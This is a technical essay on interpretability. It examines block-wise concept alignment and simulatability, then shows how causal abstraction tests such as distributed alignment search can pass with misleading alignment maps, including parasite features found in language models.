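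Another test used artificial data made by adding up known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The block-based tools recovered 93 to 97% of the variation in each shape, while a standard sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. That test favours blocks, because the data had exactly the structure the tools are designed for. The result on DINOv3 is better evidence that real models have this structure, but it doesn't show whether a person can follow a block.

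A block found like this has no natural axes. Fel and colleagues point out that rotated axes inside a block describe the same points equally well, so there is no basis for naming each coordinate separately. A user can name the whole block "rabbit face", but then has to understand how a point moves inside it.

### Mixing within blocks but not between them

Marconato and colleagues deal with these cases in their Definition 8, which they call block-wise alignment. It sorts the human concepts into non-overlapping blocks and does the same with the machine variables. Each machine block $\mathcal{J}'$ must then have the form

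$$M_{\mathcal{J}'} = \mu_{\mathcal{J}'}\big(G_{\Pi(\mathcal{J}')},\, N_{\mathcal{J}'}\big).$$

This is the earlier formula with groups in place of single variables. $\Pi(\mathcal{J}')$ identifies the one block of concepts that the machine block depends on, $\mu_{\mathcal{J}'}$ is the rule that connects them, and $N_{\mathcal{J}'}$ is noise. The new D1 lets variables mix in any way within a block but not between blocks. The new D2 requires each rule to be simulatable. It also requires the rule to be invertible once the noise has been averaged out, so that different concept values always give different average machine values. For continuous quantities, the rule and its inverse must both be smooth.

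*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) has a small example of what goes wrong when a code mixes two blocks. In the mole clinic, suppose one variable again records whether the answers to "large?" and "dark?" differ, and the other records "dark". If "large" had its own variable, a user could make the mole "not large" by setting that variable to 0. Here the correct edit for size depends on colour. She has to copy the value of "dark" into the first variable, because a mole that isn't large gives differing answers exactly when it is dark.

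Keeping blocks small also limits how much a user has to learn. Ten concepts with five levels each took 41 examples to learn when each had its own scrambled variable, and up to 9,765,625 when the code could mix them all. With five blocks of two concepts, each block has 25 combinations, so the user needs one starting example plus 24 more for each block, for a total of 121.

The new D1 allows someone to declare a single block of ten concepts. Any code that depends only on those concepts then passes D1, however badly it mixes them, so any protection against bad mixing has to come from D2.

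How much invertibility contributes to that protection depends on the kind of concept. It contributes a lot for one continuous quantity stored in one variable, because a smooth invertible rule on a range of numbers must either rise throughout or fall throughout. Invertibility then implies monotonicity, the old requirement. It contributes very little for concepts with separate levels. Machine C scrambles the size levels but is still invertible, so only the requirement that the rule be simulatable excludes it. A block of two continuous quantities is a harder case, because its rule can be smooth and invertible but still hard to follow.

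### Moving a mole across the photograph

Put the centre of the photograph at (0, 0) and move the mole from (3, 4) to (4, 4) and then to (5, 4), in centimetres. Only the horizontal position changes. One machine stores the distance and angle,

$$r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}, \qquad \theta = \text{the angle from the horizontal axis to } (x, y).$$

Another treats the position as a complex number $z = x + iy$ and stores $1/z$, which amounts to the pair

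$$\left(\frac{x}{x^2 + y^2},\ \frac{-y}{x^2 + y^2}\right).$$

| Position | Distance | Angle | First coordinate of 1/z | Second coordinate of 1/z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5.00 | 53.1° | 0.120 | −0.160 |
| (4, 4) | 5.66 | 45.0° | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| (5, 4) | 6.40 | 38.7° | 0.122 | −0.098 |

Both machines keep the full position unless the mole is exactly at the centre. (The angle jumps from 359 degrees to 0, so polar coordinates are smooth only if we treat angles as points on a circle.) In the first machine, the distance rises and the angle falls, which most people could predict from a sketch. In the second, the first coordinate rises and then falls during one steady movement to the right.

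Along a horizontal line at height $y$, the number $x/(x^2+y^2)$ increases until $x$ equals $y$ and then decreases. The turning point is at $x=4$ when the height is 4, and at $x=1$ when the height is 1. A user who has learned how the number behaves in one part of the photograph will therefore predict it wrongly in another.

A map can still be easy to understand when its output changes direction. If the mole moves from (−3, 4) through (0, 4) to (3, 4), its distance from the centre falls from 5 to 4, then rises back to 5. This is familiar from walking past a lamp post. The formula $x/(x^2+y^2)$ is harder because most people can't picture it as they can distance. In the six experiments of *The Shape of Space*, people's errors in simple visual matching tasks fitted polar coordinates better than horizontal and vertical ones, so polar coordinates may come naturally. However, the tasks tested how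 people represent locations, not whether they can predict a model's numbers.

The map $1/z$ is conformal, and Marconato and colleagues use a conformal map of an object's position as an example of an invertible transformation that "may not be simple at all to simulate". A conformal map preserves angles locally, so it rotates and rescales very small movements. With $1/z$, the rotation varies from place to place. A tiny step to the right becomes a step at 74 degrees to the horizontal when the mole is at (3, 4), at 90 degrees when it is at (4, 4), and at 103 degrees when it is at (5, 4). The first of these steps leans right and the last leans left, which explains the rise and fall in the table. Rotating a photograph by 90 degrees or enlarging it is also conformal, and both are easy to follow, so being conformal does not by itself make a map difficult for users.

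In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) proved that independent hidden factors can be recovered from data that mix them through a conformal map, under fairly mild conditions and apart from shifting the factors, rescaling them all together, and swapping or flipping axes. For a larger class of maps that includes polar coordinates, they proved only a weaker, local version. This gives mathematicians a reason to prefer conformal maps to polar coordinates, but a person using a conformal map would probably not share that preference.

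Even $1/z$ is easy for someone who thinks of it in polar terms. It replaces the distance with its reciprocal and reverses the sign of the angle. The three positions then give distances of 0.200, 0.177 and 0.156, and angles of −53.1, −45.0 and −38.7 degrees. An engineer who works with complex numbers could anticipate all of these changes, and so could many other users if the explanation displayed the block as a distance and an angle. The result of applying Definition 8 to the same machine would therefore have to depend on the person, and perhaps on how the screen displays the block.

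### Nose shape and sky colour

Marconato and colleagues say that D2 also requires the concepts in a block to be "semantically compatible". Their example of a bad block combines the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky. A change to the nose might then alter the numbers that represent the sky, and the user would have trouble working out how the machine had combined the two. Their example of a compatible block is a set of coordinates that the machine rotates and shifts before rescaling each one.

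The rotation is worth trying on both. Turn the axes of the photograph by 45 degrees, so that the machine stores

$$u = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{y - x}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

As the mole moves from (3, 4) through (4, 4) to (5, 4), *u* rises from 4.95 to 5.66 to 6.36, and *v* falls from 0.71 to 0 to −0.71. Each centimetre to the right adds 0.71 to *u* and subtracts 0.71 from *v*. A user can also say that *u* means how far the mole lies towards the upper right.

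Now let *x* be the length of a nose and *y* the blueness of the sky, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The formulas and numbers are the same, and a user who knows the rule can still calculate that a longer nose raises *u* by 0.71. But "*u* = 4.95" in an explanation could refer to a short nose under a blue sky or a long one under a grey sky, and there is no word for what the two have in common. Nothing in the mathematics distinguishes this block from the harmless one, because semantic compatibility is a relation between the concepts and the person. Marconato and colleagues call this "fundamentally a psychological issue" in the preprint, but left that sentence out of the published version.

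People can learn to treat variables as compatible even when combining them seems meaningless at first. Body mass index, for example, divides a person's weight by the square of their height. This ratio has no obvious meaning, but doctors use it every day and can tell you roughly what a value of 31 means.

### When one concept causes another

Unlike the concepts discussed so far, many concepts can't be changed without changing others. Heating a piece of iron, for example, also changes its colour. Marconato and colleagues want the machine's variables to reflect such connections. Someone who knows that heat changes a metal's colour would not accept the name "temperature" for a variable if changing it had no effect on the variable for colour.

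In their Example 2, the machine stores temperature twice, in Celsius ($M_1$) and in Fahrenheit ($M_3$), and colour once ($M_2$). The two temperature variables form one block, and the colour variable forms another. The table shows a piece of iron in four situations. The numbers are illustrative. The blue coating is heat-proof and hides any glow.

| What the user does | Celsius, $M_1$ | Fahrenheit, $M_3$ | Colour, $M_2$ |
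|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 68 | grey |
| Heats the iron to 700 °C | 700 | 1,292 | dull red |
| Coats the iron blue | 20 | 68 | blue |
| Coats it blue and heats it to 700 °C | 700 | 1,292 | blue |

Heating changes all three variables. The coating changes only colour, because colour has no effect on temperature here. When the user sets both, each block follows its own concept, and the iron's heat no longer affects the colour variable.

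The variables in the machine do not affect each other. $M_2$ turns red in the second row because the iron turned red and the machine observed it. Heat makes the iron glow in the world, and the map carries that effect over to the machine. To predict the second row, a user therefore needs to know both how each variable follows its concept and that hot iron glows.

Causal links make it harder to decide which name belongs to which variable. Imagine a fourth variable, $M_4$, that mixes temperature and colour. Both $M_4$ and $M_2$, which tracks only colour, change when the user heats the iron and when she coats it, so she can't tell them apart by doing only one at a time. She has to fix the colour with the coating first and then heat the iron. $M_2$ will stay at blue, while $M_4$ will change with the temperature.

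Proposition 4 guarantees that this works. Write $M_{\mathcal{K}}$ for a machine block, $G_{\Pi(\mathcal{K})}$ for the concepts it follows and $G_{-\Pi(\mathcal{K})}$ for everything else. If the representation is block-wise aligned, then for any values *g* and *g′*,

$$p\big(M_{\mathcal{K}} \mid do(G_{\Pi(\mathcal{K})} \leftarrow g,\ G_{-\Pi(\mathcal{K})} \leftarrow g')\big) = p\big(M_{\mathcal{K}} \mid do(G_{\Pi(\mathcal{K})} \leftarrow g)\big).$$

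The first half of the proposition is that once a block's own concepts have been forced to particular values, forcing the other concepts doesn't affect the block. This follows from D1, because the block depends only on its own concepts and noise. The second half is that forcing the block's own concepts to different values produces, on average, different values in the block, which follows from invertibility.

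Marconato and colleagues conclude that users can transfer names successfully even in this general case, "assuming not too many factors are changed at a time". They don't say how many is too many, or what counts as changing a factor. Heating the iron is one action, but it also makes the iron longer, softer and a poorer conductor of electricity. If the machine has a block for each of these properties, including temperature, turning one knob changes them all. The proviso would allow this if it limits how many knobs the user turns, but might not if it limits how many concepts change. The second reading fits the purpose better, because the user has to keep track of every change, whether or not she made it directly. On that reading, the proviso restricts the subject matter as well as the user's behaviour, because she may be unable to change only a few concepts at a time when they are closely connected.

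### Does block alignment ensure that users can follow?

In the same passage, Marconato and colleagues write that alignment between blocks "ensures the transformation α is simulatable", where α is the whole map from concepts to machine variables. But D2 already requires each block's rule to be simulatable, so for a single block the conclusion repeats part of the definition.

The parts of the definition used in the mathematics don't lead to it either. The proof of Proposition 4 never uses simulatability, so the proposition also holds for a machine that stores positions as $1/z$ or scrambles its size levels. Zaghw and colleagues reach a similar result by asking how far one can re-encode the blocks of a complex model without breaking a causal abstraction, which is a match between interventions on a simple model and interventions on the complex one. Any invertible change within blocks preserves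 the match, as long as the list of which block goes with which concept stays up to date and people intervene on whole blocks. Apart from moving variables to new positions, no wider class of changes preserves every such abstraction. Recoding a position as $1/z$ therefore preserves the causal structure, though the user may not understand the recoded position.

For the map as a whole, the claim is that a user who can follow each block can follow all of them together. D1 gives a good reason to believe this, since she can work out one block at a time and never has to revise her answer because of another block. But twenty easy predictions may still be more than she can manage at once, which is presumably why there is a proviso about too many factors. She must also know how her own concepts affect one another. If she doesn't know that heat makes iron a poorer conductor, the variable for conductivity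 will surprise her even when its rule is just a change of units. Definition 8 covers the rules from concepts to variables and assumes she already has this other knowledge.

Which rules qualify remains open because it depends on the user. Marconato and colleagues describe a limitation of Definition 8, which is that it is hard to capture what a user understands, and they concede that no existing metric suits blocks or causally connected concepts. For single concepts, they suggest checking whether larger changes in the concept produce larger changes in the machine's variables. By this measure, $1/z$ would look rather good for the three positions of the mole. Moving two centimetres, from (3, 4) to (5, 4), shifts the pair of numbers by a distance of 0.062, while the two one-centimetre moves shift it by 0.035 and 0.028. But the measure would miss the reversal in the first coordinate, which is what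 a person reading the numbers gets wrong.

### When the machine has different causal links

So far, the user has changed the iron and watched the machine. If she can't heat the iron or find a photograph of it hot, she can still overwrite the machine's temperature variable and see what follows. What she sees then depends on the causal links between the machine's own variables, which block alignment doesn't restrict.

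Marconato and colleagues add a condition for this case, in Definition 9. Let $p_H$ be the distribution that follows from the user's causal model of her concepts, $p_M$ the distribution that follows from the machine's causal model of its variables, and β a block-aligned map from the first to the second. The machine's model is an aligned causal abstraction of the user's if, for every intervention on any set of concepts $H_{\mathcal{I}}$,

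$$\beta_*\, p_H\big(H \mid do(H_{\mathcal{I}} \leftarrow h_{\mathcal{I}})\big) = p_M\big(M \mid do(M_{\mathcal{J}} \leftarrow m_{\mathcal{J}})\big).$$

Here $M_{\mathcal{J}}$ contains the machine variables that follow the chosen concepts, $m_{\mathcal{J}}$ contains the values that β gives them, and $\beta_*$ applies β to a whole distribution. The two sides of the equation describe two routes that must give the same result. On the left, the user makes the change in her head, works out its consequences, and translates the result into machine variables. On the right, she translates the change first, and the machine then computes the consequences.

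The intervention has to set every variable in a block. If someone sets the Celsius variable to 700 but leaves the Fahrenheit variable at 68, the machine is in a state that no piece of iron could produce.

Their Example 3 has one variable for temperature and one for colour, each perfectly aligned with its concept. Temperature affects colour in the user's model, but the two variables are not connected in the machine's model. On the left route, the user reasons that iron at 700 °C will glow dull red, and β translates this into 700 for temperature and "dull red" for colour. On the right route, she overwrites the temperature variable with 700, and the colour variable stays at "grey". If the machine warns people away from metal that looks red, she will expect a warning and not get one.

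Overwriting one concept value in a standard concept bottleneck model leaves the others unchanged. A radiologist who corrects one finding on a knee x-ray and expects a related finding to change with it will be wrong, even if she understands both variables.

The earlier conclusion about names therefore needs correcting. Marconato and colleagues first say that block alignment is sufficient for name transfer in the general case, then say that it isn't when the machine's causal model differs greatly from the user's. Both statements can be true if the first is about changes to the iron and the second is about changes to the machine's variables. An explanation would need to make clear which kind of change it supports, because the question "what if the temperature were 700?" has a different answer for each.

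Definition 9 may also be stricter than prediction requires. A user who is told that the machine's variables don't affect one another can correctly predict that the colour variable will stay at "grey", but the definition still isn't met, because her causal model of the world differs from the machine's. The definition can also be met when that shouldn't reassure anyone, because it compares the machine with what the user believes about the world. If she wrongly thinks that painting iron red will heat it, a machine with the same mistake in its links could meet the definition, and all her predictions about the machine would be correct.

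## Can an explanation pass causal tests and still tell the user nothing?

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often suspect that a network solves a task with a short algorithm. Comparing the algorithm's answers with the network's can't confirm this, because different algorithms can give the same answers. A stricter test is whether the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that the two still agree after matching interventions on their intermediate steps.

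Marconato and colleagues point out in a footnote that the standard definitions of causal abstraction don't require the map between an algorithm's variables and the network's to be simulatable. An algorithm could therefore pass every test even if nobody can understand the map. Aligned causal abstraction does require a simulatable map, but the common testing tools follow the standard definitions.

### Swapping values between two runs

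*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies these tests with a task on four items. The network's output must indicate whether "are the first two items equal?" has the same answer as "are the last two equal?". One algorithm for this computes the two answers separately and then compares them.

In the base input circle, circle, square, star, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "no". In another input, the source, the first pair doesn't match. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but replaces the first answer with its value from the source. Both answers are now "no", so they agree, and the output should change to "yes".

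To repeat this in the network, someone has to decide which activations hold the first answer. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map φ. This is an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activations as an equal number of candidate variables. They assign some of these variables to the first answer and some to the second, and leave the rest unassigned. They run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer, apply φ to both sets of activations, and copy the variables for the first answer from the source into the base. Then they apply the inverse of φ to get ordinary activations again and let the network finish. If *A* stands for the copied variables and −*A* for all the others, the new activations are

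$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_{A},\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{-A}\big).$$

Distributed alignment search, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, looks for a φ that makes such swaps succeed. The researcher decides in advance how many candidate variables each step of the algorithm gets. Training then adjusts φ by gradient descent so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. The score is the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of *N* new swaps on which the two agree:

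$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{network's output after swap } n = \text{algorithm's output after swap } n\big].$$

With this method, researchers check only the final outputs, and they take a φ that gets those outputs right as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

The user can easily understand the variables in such an explanation. "The first two items are equal" is true exactly when they are equal, so the concept transformation is very simple. Any difficulty lies in φ, which connects the variable to the activations. She doesn't need φ to understand what the variable means, but she needs some reason to trust it if she wants to know what the network does.

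### A map that does the network's work

Suppose that a layer copies two bits, *a* and *b*, and that the next layer outputs *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Someone proposes that the copying layer has already computed the XOR and that the next layer merely passes it on. As an alignment map they use

$$\phi(a, b) = (a \text{ XOR } b,\ b).$$

This is invertible, because taking the XOR of the two new variables gives back *a*. The first new variable is supposed to be the result the layer computed. The table shows four swaps.

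| Base (*a*, *b*) | Source (*a*, *b*) | Variables after the swap | Activations after φ⁻¹ | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The other twelve combinations of base and source succeed too. If the source bits are *a*′ and *b*′, the inverse map sets the first activation to *a*′ XOR *b*′ XOR *b*. The next layer XORs this with *b*, which cancels the *b* and leaves *a*′ XOR *b*′, as predicted. So the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100% for a layer that only copies. Without the map, treating the first bit as the XOR works in only 8 of the 16 cases, those where *b* is the same in both inputs.

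A user who can read the formula for φ can see that φ itself computes XOR. If φ were a trained neural network computing the same function, she would see only the score of 100% and the statement that the layer computes XOR.

The score correctly shows that the copying layer contains enough information to determine the XOR, and that one can control the output by changing that information. But it doesn't show that the layer has computed anything. An engineer who tried to disable the XOR by editing the weights that lead into this layer would find only weights that copy bits.

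### Why a suitable map almost always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the alignment map can be any invertible function and five assumptions hold, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it (Theorem 1).

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
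2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. From every layer, each possible output is reachable, in the sense that some activations would make it the clear winner.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from actual inputs, including values from runs that already contained a swap. Researchers use these kinds of swaps when they test in practice.

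The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. There are only countably many inputs and far more real numbers, so φ can give each input its own number. It does this separately for every candidate variable, so any single variable is enough to identify the input. The input determines the value the algorithm would have at each step. Every variable therefore carries the information the algorithm needs, whether or not the network computed that step.

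Swaps create combinations that no input produces, such as input 17's number in one variable and input 42's in the others. Suppose the algorithm prescribes the output "yes" for this combination. By the third assumption, some activations would make the rest of the network output "yes". There are uncountably many of them, because an output that clearly scores highest still does so after a slight change in the activations. The inverse of φ can therefore send the combination to one that isn't yet in use. Repeating this for every combination makes every swap succeed, but only because the map φ stores all the answers and the rest of the network just outputs them.

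Some of the assumptions can fail. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for randomly initialised transformers, the architecture behind language models, but their proof treats the weights as exact real numbers, and computers round them. They consider the third assumption realistic in practice, although it may fail for language models with large vocabularies, where some words might never be the model's top prediction. A more serious limitation is that the theorem proves only that a map exists, not that training could find it or that a map learned from some inputs would work on others. Sutter, Minder and colleagues themselves describe the construction as a form of "extreme overfitting".

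### Networks that pass without being able to do the task

To find out what training can achieve, Sutter, Minder and colleagues compared alignment maps of different power. The simplest left the neurons as they were. Linear maps could rotate or reflect the activations. The most powerful were invertible neural networks, which could transform the activations in complicated, nonlinear ways.

They first trained small networks, with three layers of 16 neurons, on the four-item equality task. With linear maps, the algorithm that works out both equalities matched the early layers much better than the third, which could suggest that the third layer no longer holds the two answers separately. This pattern disappeared with the non-linear maps, where accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. They then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the most complex maps still reached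 over 80% accuracy on this yes-or-no task.

However, one algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the output in one step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggest that the maps were too small for it, because the first item does appear to be present in the activations. So whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm may depend on how powerful the map is, both when the test fails and when it passes.

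The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with public versions from different stages of training. The models had to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the first or second person named does the giving, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet near-perfect maps existed for randomly initialised models of all four sizes, down to 31 million parameters. An eight-layer map for the 410-million model was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, although the model only began to do the task at around step 3,000.

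Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the maps on two passes through a million swaps, so the maps had plenty of opportunity to learn the task themselves. For the smallest random model, the error barely moved for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly. The success also depended on familiar names. The main experiments tested the maps on new sentences but reused names from training. When the test used new names as well, they found no working map for the random 410-million-parameter model. The fully trained model still matched perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one.

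None of these experiments tells us which algorithm the trained networks really use. A further one does, because the researchers built the algorithm in. The task takes six items and asks whether

$$(x_1 = x_2 \text{ and } x_3 = x_4) \text{ or } (x_3 = x_4 \text{ and } x_5 = x_6).$$

One can also calculate this as "$x_3 = x_4$, and either $x_1 = x_2$ or $x_5 = x_6$", which gives the same answers from different intermediate steps. They trained a network to hold the intermediate steps of the first version in its second layer. In this layer, linear maps matched the first version perfectly and the second only about 75% of the time. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished. When they trained a network on the second version instead, linear maps favored that version and matched the first only about 65% of the time, while non-linear maps matched both perfectly. A test that can't distinguish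 the algorithm a network was trained to use from one it wasn't is of little use for finding out how other networks work.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps, as most researchers already do, doesn't solve this problem. In its opening thought experiment, a language model writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. A number *n* in one layer controls the choice, with positive values producing "is" and negative values producing "are". An added neuron, *g*, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model writes.

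We can also describe the two numbers as *p* = *g* − *n* and *q* = *g* + *n*. Apart from scale, this is just a rotation by 45 degrees. The table uses illustrative values to show what happens if someone copies *p* from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man.

| | *g* | *n* | *p* | *q* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" (base) | −1 | 0.4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | is |
| "The woman" (source) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | is |
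| Base with the source's *p* | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | are |

After the swap, the model outputs "the man are". Swapping in the other direction leaves "the woman is" unchanged. It looks as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It needs one direction in the activations that separates two kinds of input, and another that steers the output, and the two don't have to be related. A linear map can take the difference between two inputs along the first direction, multiply it by some factor λ, and add the result along the second. Let *D* be the smallest distance between the two kinds of input along the first direction and *W* the largest distance between inputs of the same kind. Let *T* be how far a state may have to move along the second direction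 to change the output, and *S* the distance that is always safe. The trick works if λ*D* exceeds *T* while λ*W* stays below *S*. Such a factor exists whenever

$$\frac{T}{D} < \frac{S}{W}.$$

Their theorem for linear maps essentially requires the two kinds of input to form tight clusters that are far enough apart. The conditions are stricter for rotations, because λ can't be chosen freely, but parasites remain possible.

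They then looked for parasites in real models, where nobody had added a neuron. Their maps were slightly more flexible than the usual rotations, because they could also stretch or skew two of the layer's coordinates after rotating it. The first task was the one from the thought experiment, in which a singular subject's gender is supposed to determine whether the verb is singular or plural. No competent model does this, yet the maps gave gender strong control over the verb in Pythia-1b. In Qwen2-1.5b, a swap using the more flexible map in the best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a pure rotation. In GPT-2 medium, pure rotations did about as well as the more flexible maps, multiplying the odds by 12 or 13, so the rotations may have found parasites too.

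A reader would reject this explanation immediately, and running the model without swaps would show that it writes "the woman is". The explanation for the second task is harder to dismiss, because a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed its variable as plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model also has a "carry" variable, then copying its "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work with rotations couldn't find this variable in Llama-3.1-8b, which does such sums almost perfectly, but the more flexible maps found one that controls the answer.

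Sutter, Yao and colleagues give several reasons to think that it is a parasite. They trained new maps to make the same information shift the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, and each worked at least 96.6% of the time. Carrying has nothing to do with changing an answer by 3, so success in shifting it by 10 is poor evidence that the model carries. When they removed the two coordinates the original map had found, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13. The fall is slightly larger than chance would suggest, but far too small for a variable that half of all such sums should depend on. But a model may compensate for a missing part, so this test alone can't settle the matter.

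The definition of a parasite is also open to some dispute, because the two directions it joins must be causally independent, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues define causal independence only informally. Gender and the number of the verb are clearly independent, but this is less clear for carrying and a change of ten, which are linked in arithmetic. Their conclusion for addition therefore depends on the other evidence. They also accept that the model may have a genuine carry variable in some non-linear form.

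### The defence of causal abstraction

Proponents have answered a similar criticism before. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap changes the output through a normally dormant pathway. They objected that part of the change occurs in directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that this needn't make an explanation unfaithful. Geiger is an author of both papers. Suppose a layer records a real variable by moving 3 units along one axis and 4 along another, and later layers use only the second axis. An accurate swap has to copy both movements, including the one that later layers ignore. Rejecting variables for this reason would rule out many real ones.

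This seems right, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues adjust their complaint accordingly. They consider a parasite unfaithful because the map joins two things that the model handles separately, not merely because it uses an unread direction. In the gender neuron example, *n* is an active direction, but nothing in the model connects it with *g*.

A proponent could also say that the theorem about unrestricted maps refutes a position nobody holds. Researchers normally use rotations, and the definition of causal abstraction still explains well what it would mean for a network to implement an algorithm. In the experiment with the two logical formulas, the results with linear maps clearly favoured the algorithm that was really there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues largely agree, and advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant information linearly. But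 they object that this belief needs separate evidence, because a test that assumes linear encoding can't also establish it. There is growing evidence of other encodings, such as the helix along which some language models arrange numbers.

### Which limits on the map would help?

Allowing only linear maps excludes the XOR formula above, since XOR isn't a linear function of two ordinary numbers, but it doesn't necessarily exclude the conclusion. Suppose the next layer computes XOR by checking whether the difference *a* − *b* is zero. The linear map (*a*, *b*) → (*a* − *b*, *b*) then passes all 16 swaps as well, if we count a difference of 1 or −1 as "XOR is 1". Some swaps produce activations that never occur normally, such as *a* = 2, but the next layer handles them as predicted.

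A rotation is linear, and mathematically about as simple as a map gets, but that doesn't mean a person can follow it. In a layer with 1,024 neurons, a rotation has 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 free parameters. This number overstates the problem somewhat. If the swap copies half of the candidate variables, only the choice of that half affects the result, and 262,144 numbers are enough to specify it. If it copies a single variable, 1,023 are enough. But even then, to calculate the variable's value for one input, a user would have to multiply each of the 1,024 activations by its weight and add up the products. She could do each step without learning why this combination should mean "singular".

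Testing on new material is a more promising restriction. The random Pythia model's map failed with new names while the trained model's map passed, and no user had to understand either map to see the difference. However, parasitic maps can generalise too. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8b sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to make the sentence's topic, entertainment or food, control the answer. Swapping the topic still multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37 when the test used nouns and adjectives absent from training. New words don't rule out a parasitic map if the same two unrelated directions are available for them.

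One could also penalise complicated maps. Researchers earlier debated this for probes, which are small models that learn to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe may work out the property for itself, or memorise it word by word, so a high score is weak evidence of what the network represents, but a weak probe may miss information that is there. The field never agreed on a solution, though Sutter, Minder and colleagues list several proposals. Hewitt and Liang suggested checking how well the same probe can learn arbitrary labels. Pimentel and colleagues wanted to report accuracy and complexity together, so that readers could see how much complexity each gain in accuracy required. Voita and Titov measured how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the help of the probe, which penalises complicated probes.

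For alignment maps, the trade-off does provide useful information. As the largest Pythia model learned to complete the sentences, simpler maps became sufficient. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. This suggests that the network learned to do computation that the map had to do at first. Still, Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument for the linear map, and nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity is too much. A limit on complexity would also have to be very strict to rule out the map in the copying example, because that map contains only a single XOR.

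Hewitt and Liang's check is easier to transfer. The experiment with shifts of 1 to 9 is essentially the same idea, since it tests whether the map could score equally well on a clearly false claim. If it could, the score is weak evidence for the claim someone wants to make.

A different kind of limit would require φ itself to be simulatable, which would exclude the eight-layer maps and let a user see the XOR in the formula for the copying layer. But, as with concept transformations, a map that she can follow may still support a false explanation. In the gender example, anyone can calculate *g* − *n* and the swaps succeed, but gender still doesn't determine the verb. She can see from the formula that the variable combines gender with number, but to find out that the model never combines them, she also has to know that *g* has no outgoing connections, or remove *g* and see that nothing changes.

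A simulatable φ makes an explanation easier to check, but it doesn't replace the checking, and it probably isn't necessary. If a linear map works on new material, fails on false claims, and finds variables the model needs, there is good reason to believe the explanation even if nobody can follow the rotation. The case for requiring simulatability is stronger for the user's own map, from her concepts to the named variables, because she can't learn what "size = 0.7" means from any experiment on the network.

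### Complexity in the explanation itself

The copying example has two correct descriptions of the same swaps. In the first, the layer contains the XOR of two bits, the next layer passes it on, and the alignment map is complicated. In the second, the layer copies the two bits, the next layer computes their XOR, and the alignment map leaves its input unchanged. The second description has a simpler map but a more complicated algorithm. With only two bits, the added complexity hardly matters, and the second description is clearly better.

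Suppose someone offers a large network as an explanation of itself. Each neuron stands for itself, so φ is the identity, and the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. No map is easier to follow, but the algorithm has millions of steps and therefore fails Lipton's test.

Circuits can have the same problem on a smaller scale. A circuit is a part of a network that is sufficient for some task, such as a few dozen components and the connections between them. Researchers who present the circuit as its own interpretation avoid distorting it with an elaborate map, but the reader gets a wiring diagram with labels such as "layer 9, component 6". To tell her what the component does, they have to describe it, for example as "finds the repeated name", which again raises the question of how the description relates to the component's values.

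Barbiero and colleagues (2025) take the more permissive view that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation. Their underlying condition, inference equivariance, is that a user should get the same result whether she translates the machine's input into her own terms and reasons from there, or runs the machine and translates its output. Suppose a machine predicts that the temperature will rise by 18 degrees Fahrenheit, from 68 to 86. A user who thinks in Celsius can translate 68 to 20 and add 10, or she can translate 86 directly, and she gets 30 either way.

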